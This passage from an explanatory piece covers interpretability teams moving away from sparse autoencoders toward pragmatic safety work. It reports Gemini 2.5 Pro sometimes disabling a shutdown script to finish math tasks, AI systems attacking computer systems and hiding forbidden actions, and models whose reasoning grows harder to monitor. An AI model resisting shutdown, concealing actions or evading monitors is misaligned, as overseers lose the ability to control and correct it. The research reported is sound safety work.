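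By December 2025 the team had given up the goal of almost completely reverse-engineering networks. Under its "pragmatic" programme, researchers choose a problem that matters for AI safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. Nanda and colleagues explain that the team had spent much of 2024 reducing SAEs' error at a given sparsity without knowing how useful a lower error would be. They still consider SAEs powerful for discovery, but not useful enough to justify how much the field had invested in them. They also think very capable AI may arrive fairly soon, which adds urgency.

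In one of their examples, a simple method made it unnecessary to examine the model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

A critic of the programme replied that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for, and that demanding a practical benefit steers researchers away from fundamental discoveries. Nanda and colleagues concede that the critic might be right, and want some researchers to keep following their curiosity. They argue only that researchers already favour curiosity-driven work more than its value justifies. The two sides therefore disagree about which ideas to pursue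 rather than which to accept.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey points out that AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that someone has to investigate why. These reasons concern urgency and would apply even if dictionaries had found a network's true units.

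Lindsey also expects that reading what models write will reveal less in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. DeepMind could explain Gemini's behaviour with little effort because the source of the confusion appeared in the text Gemini wrote. As models write down less, researchers will need tools that read activations more, though these need not be dictionaries.
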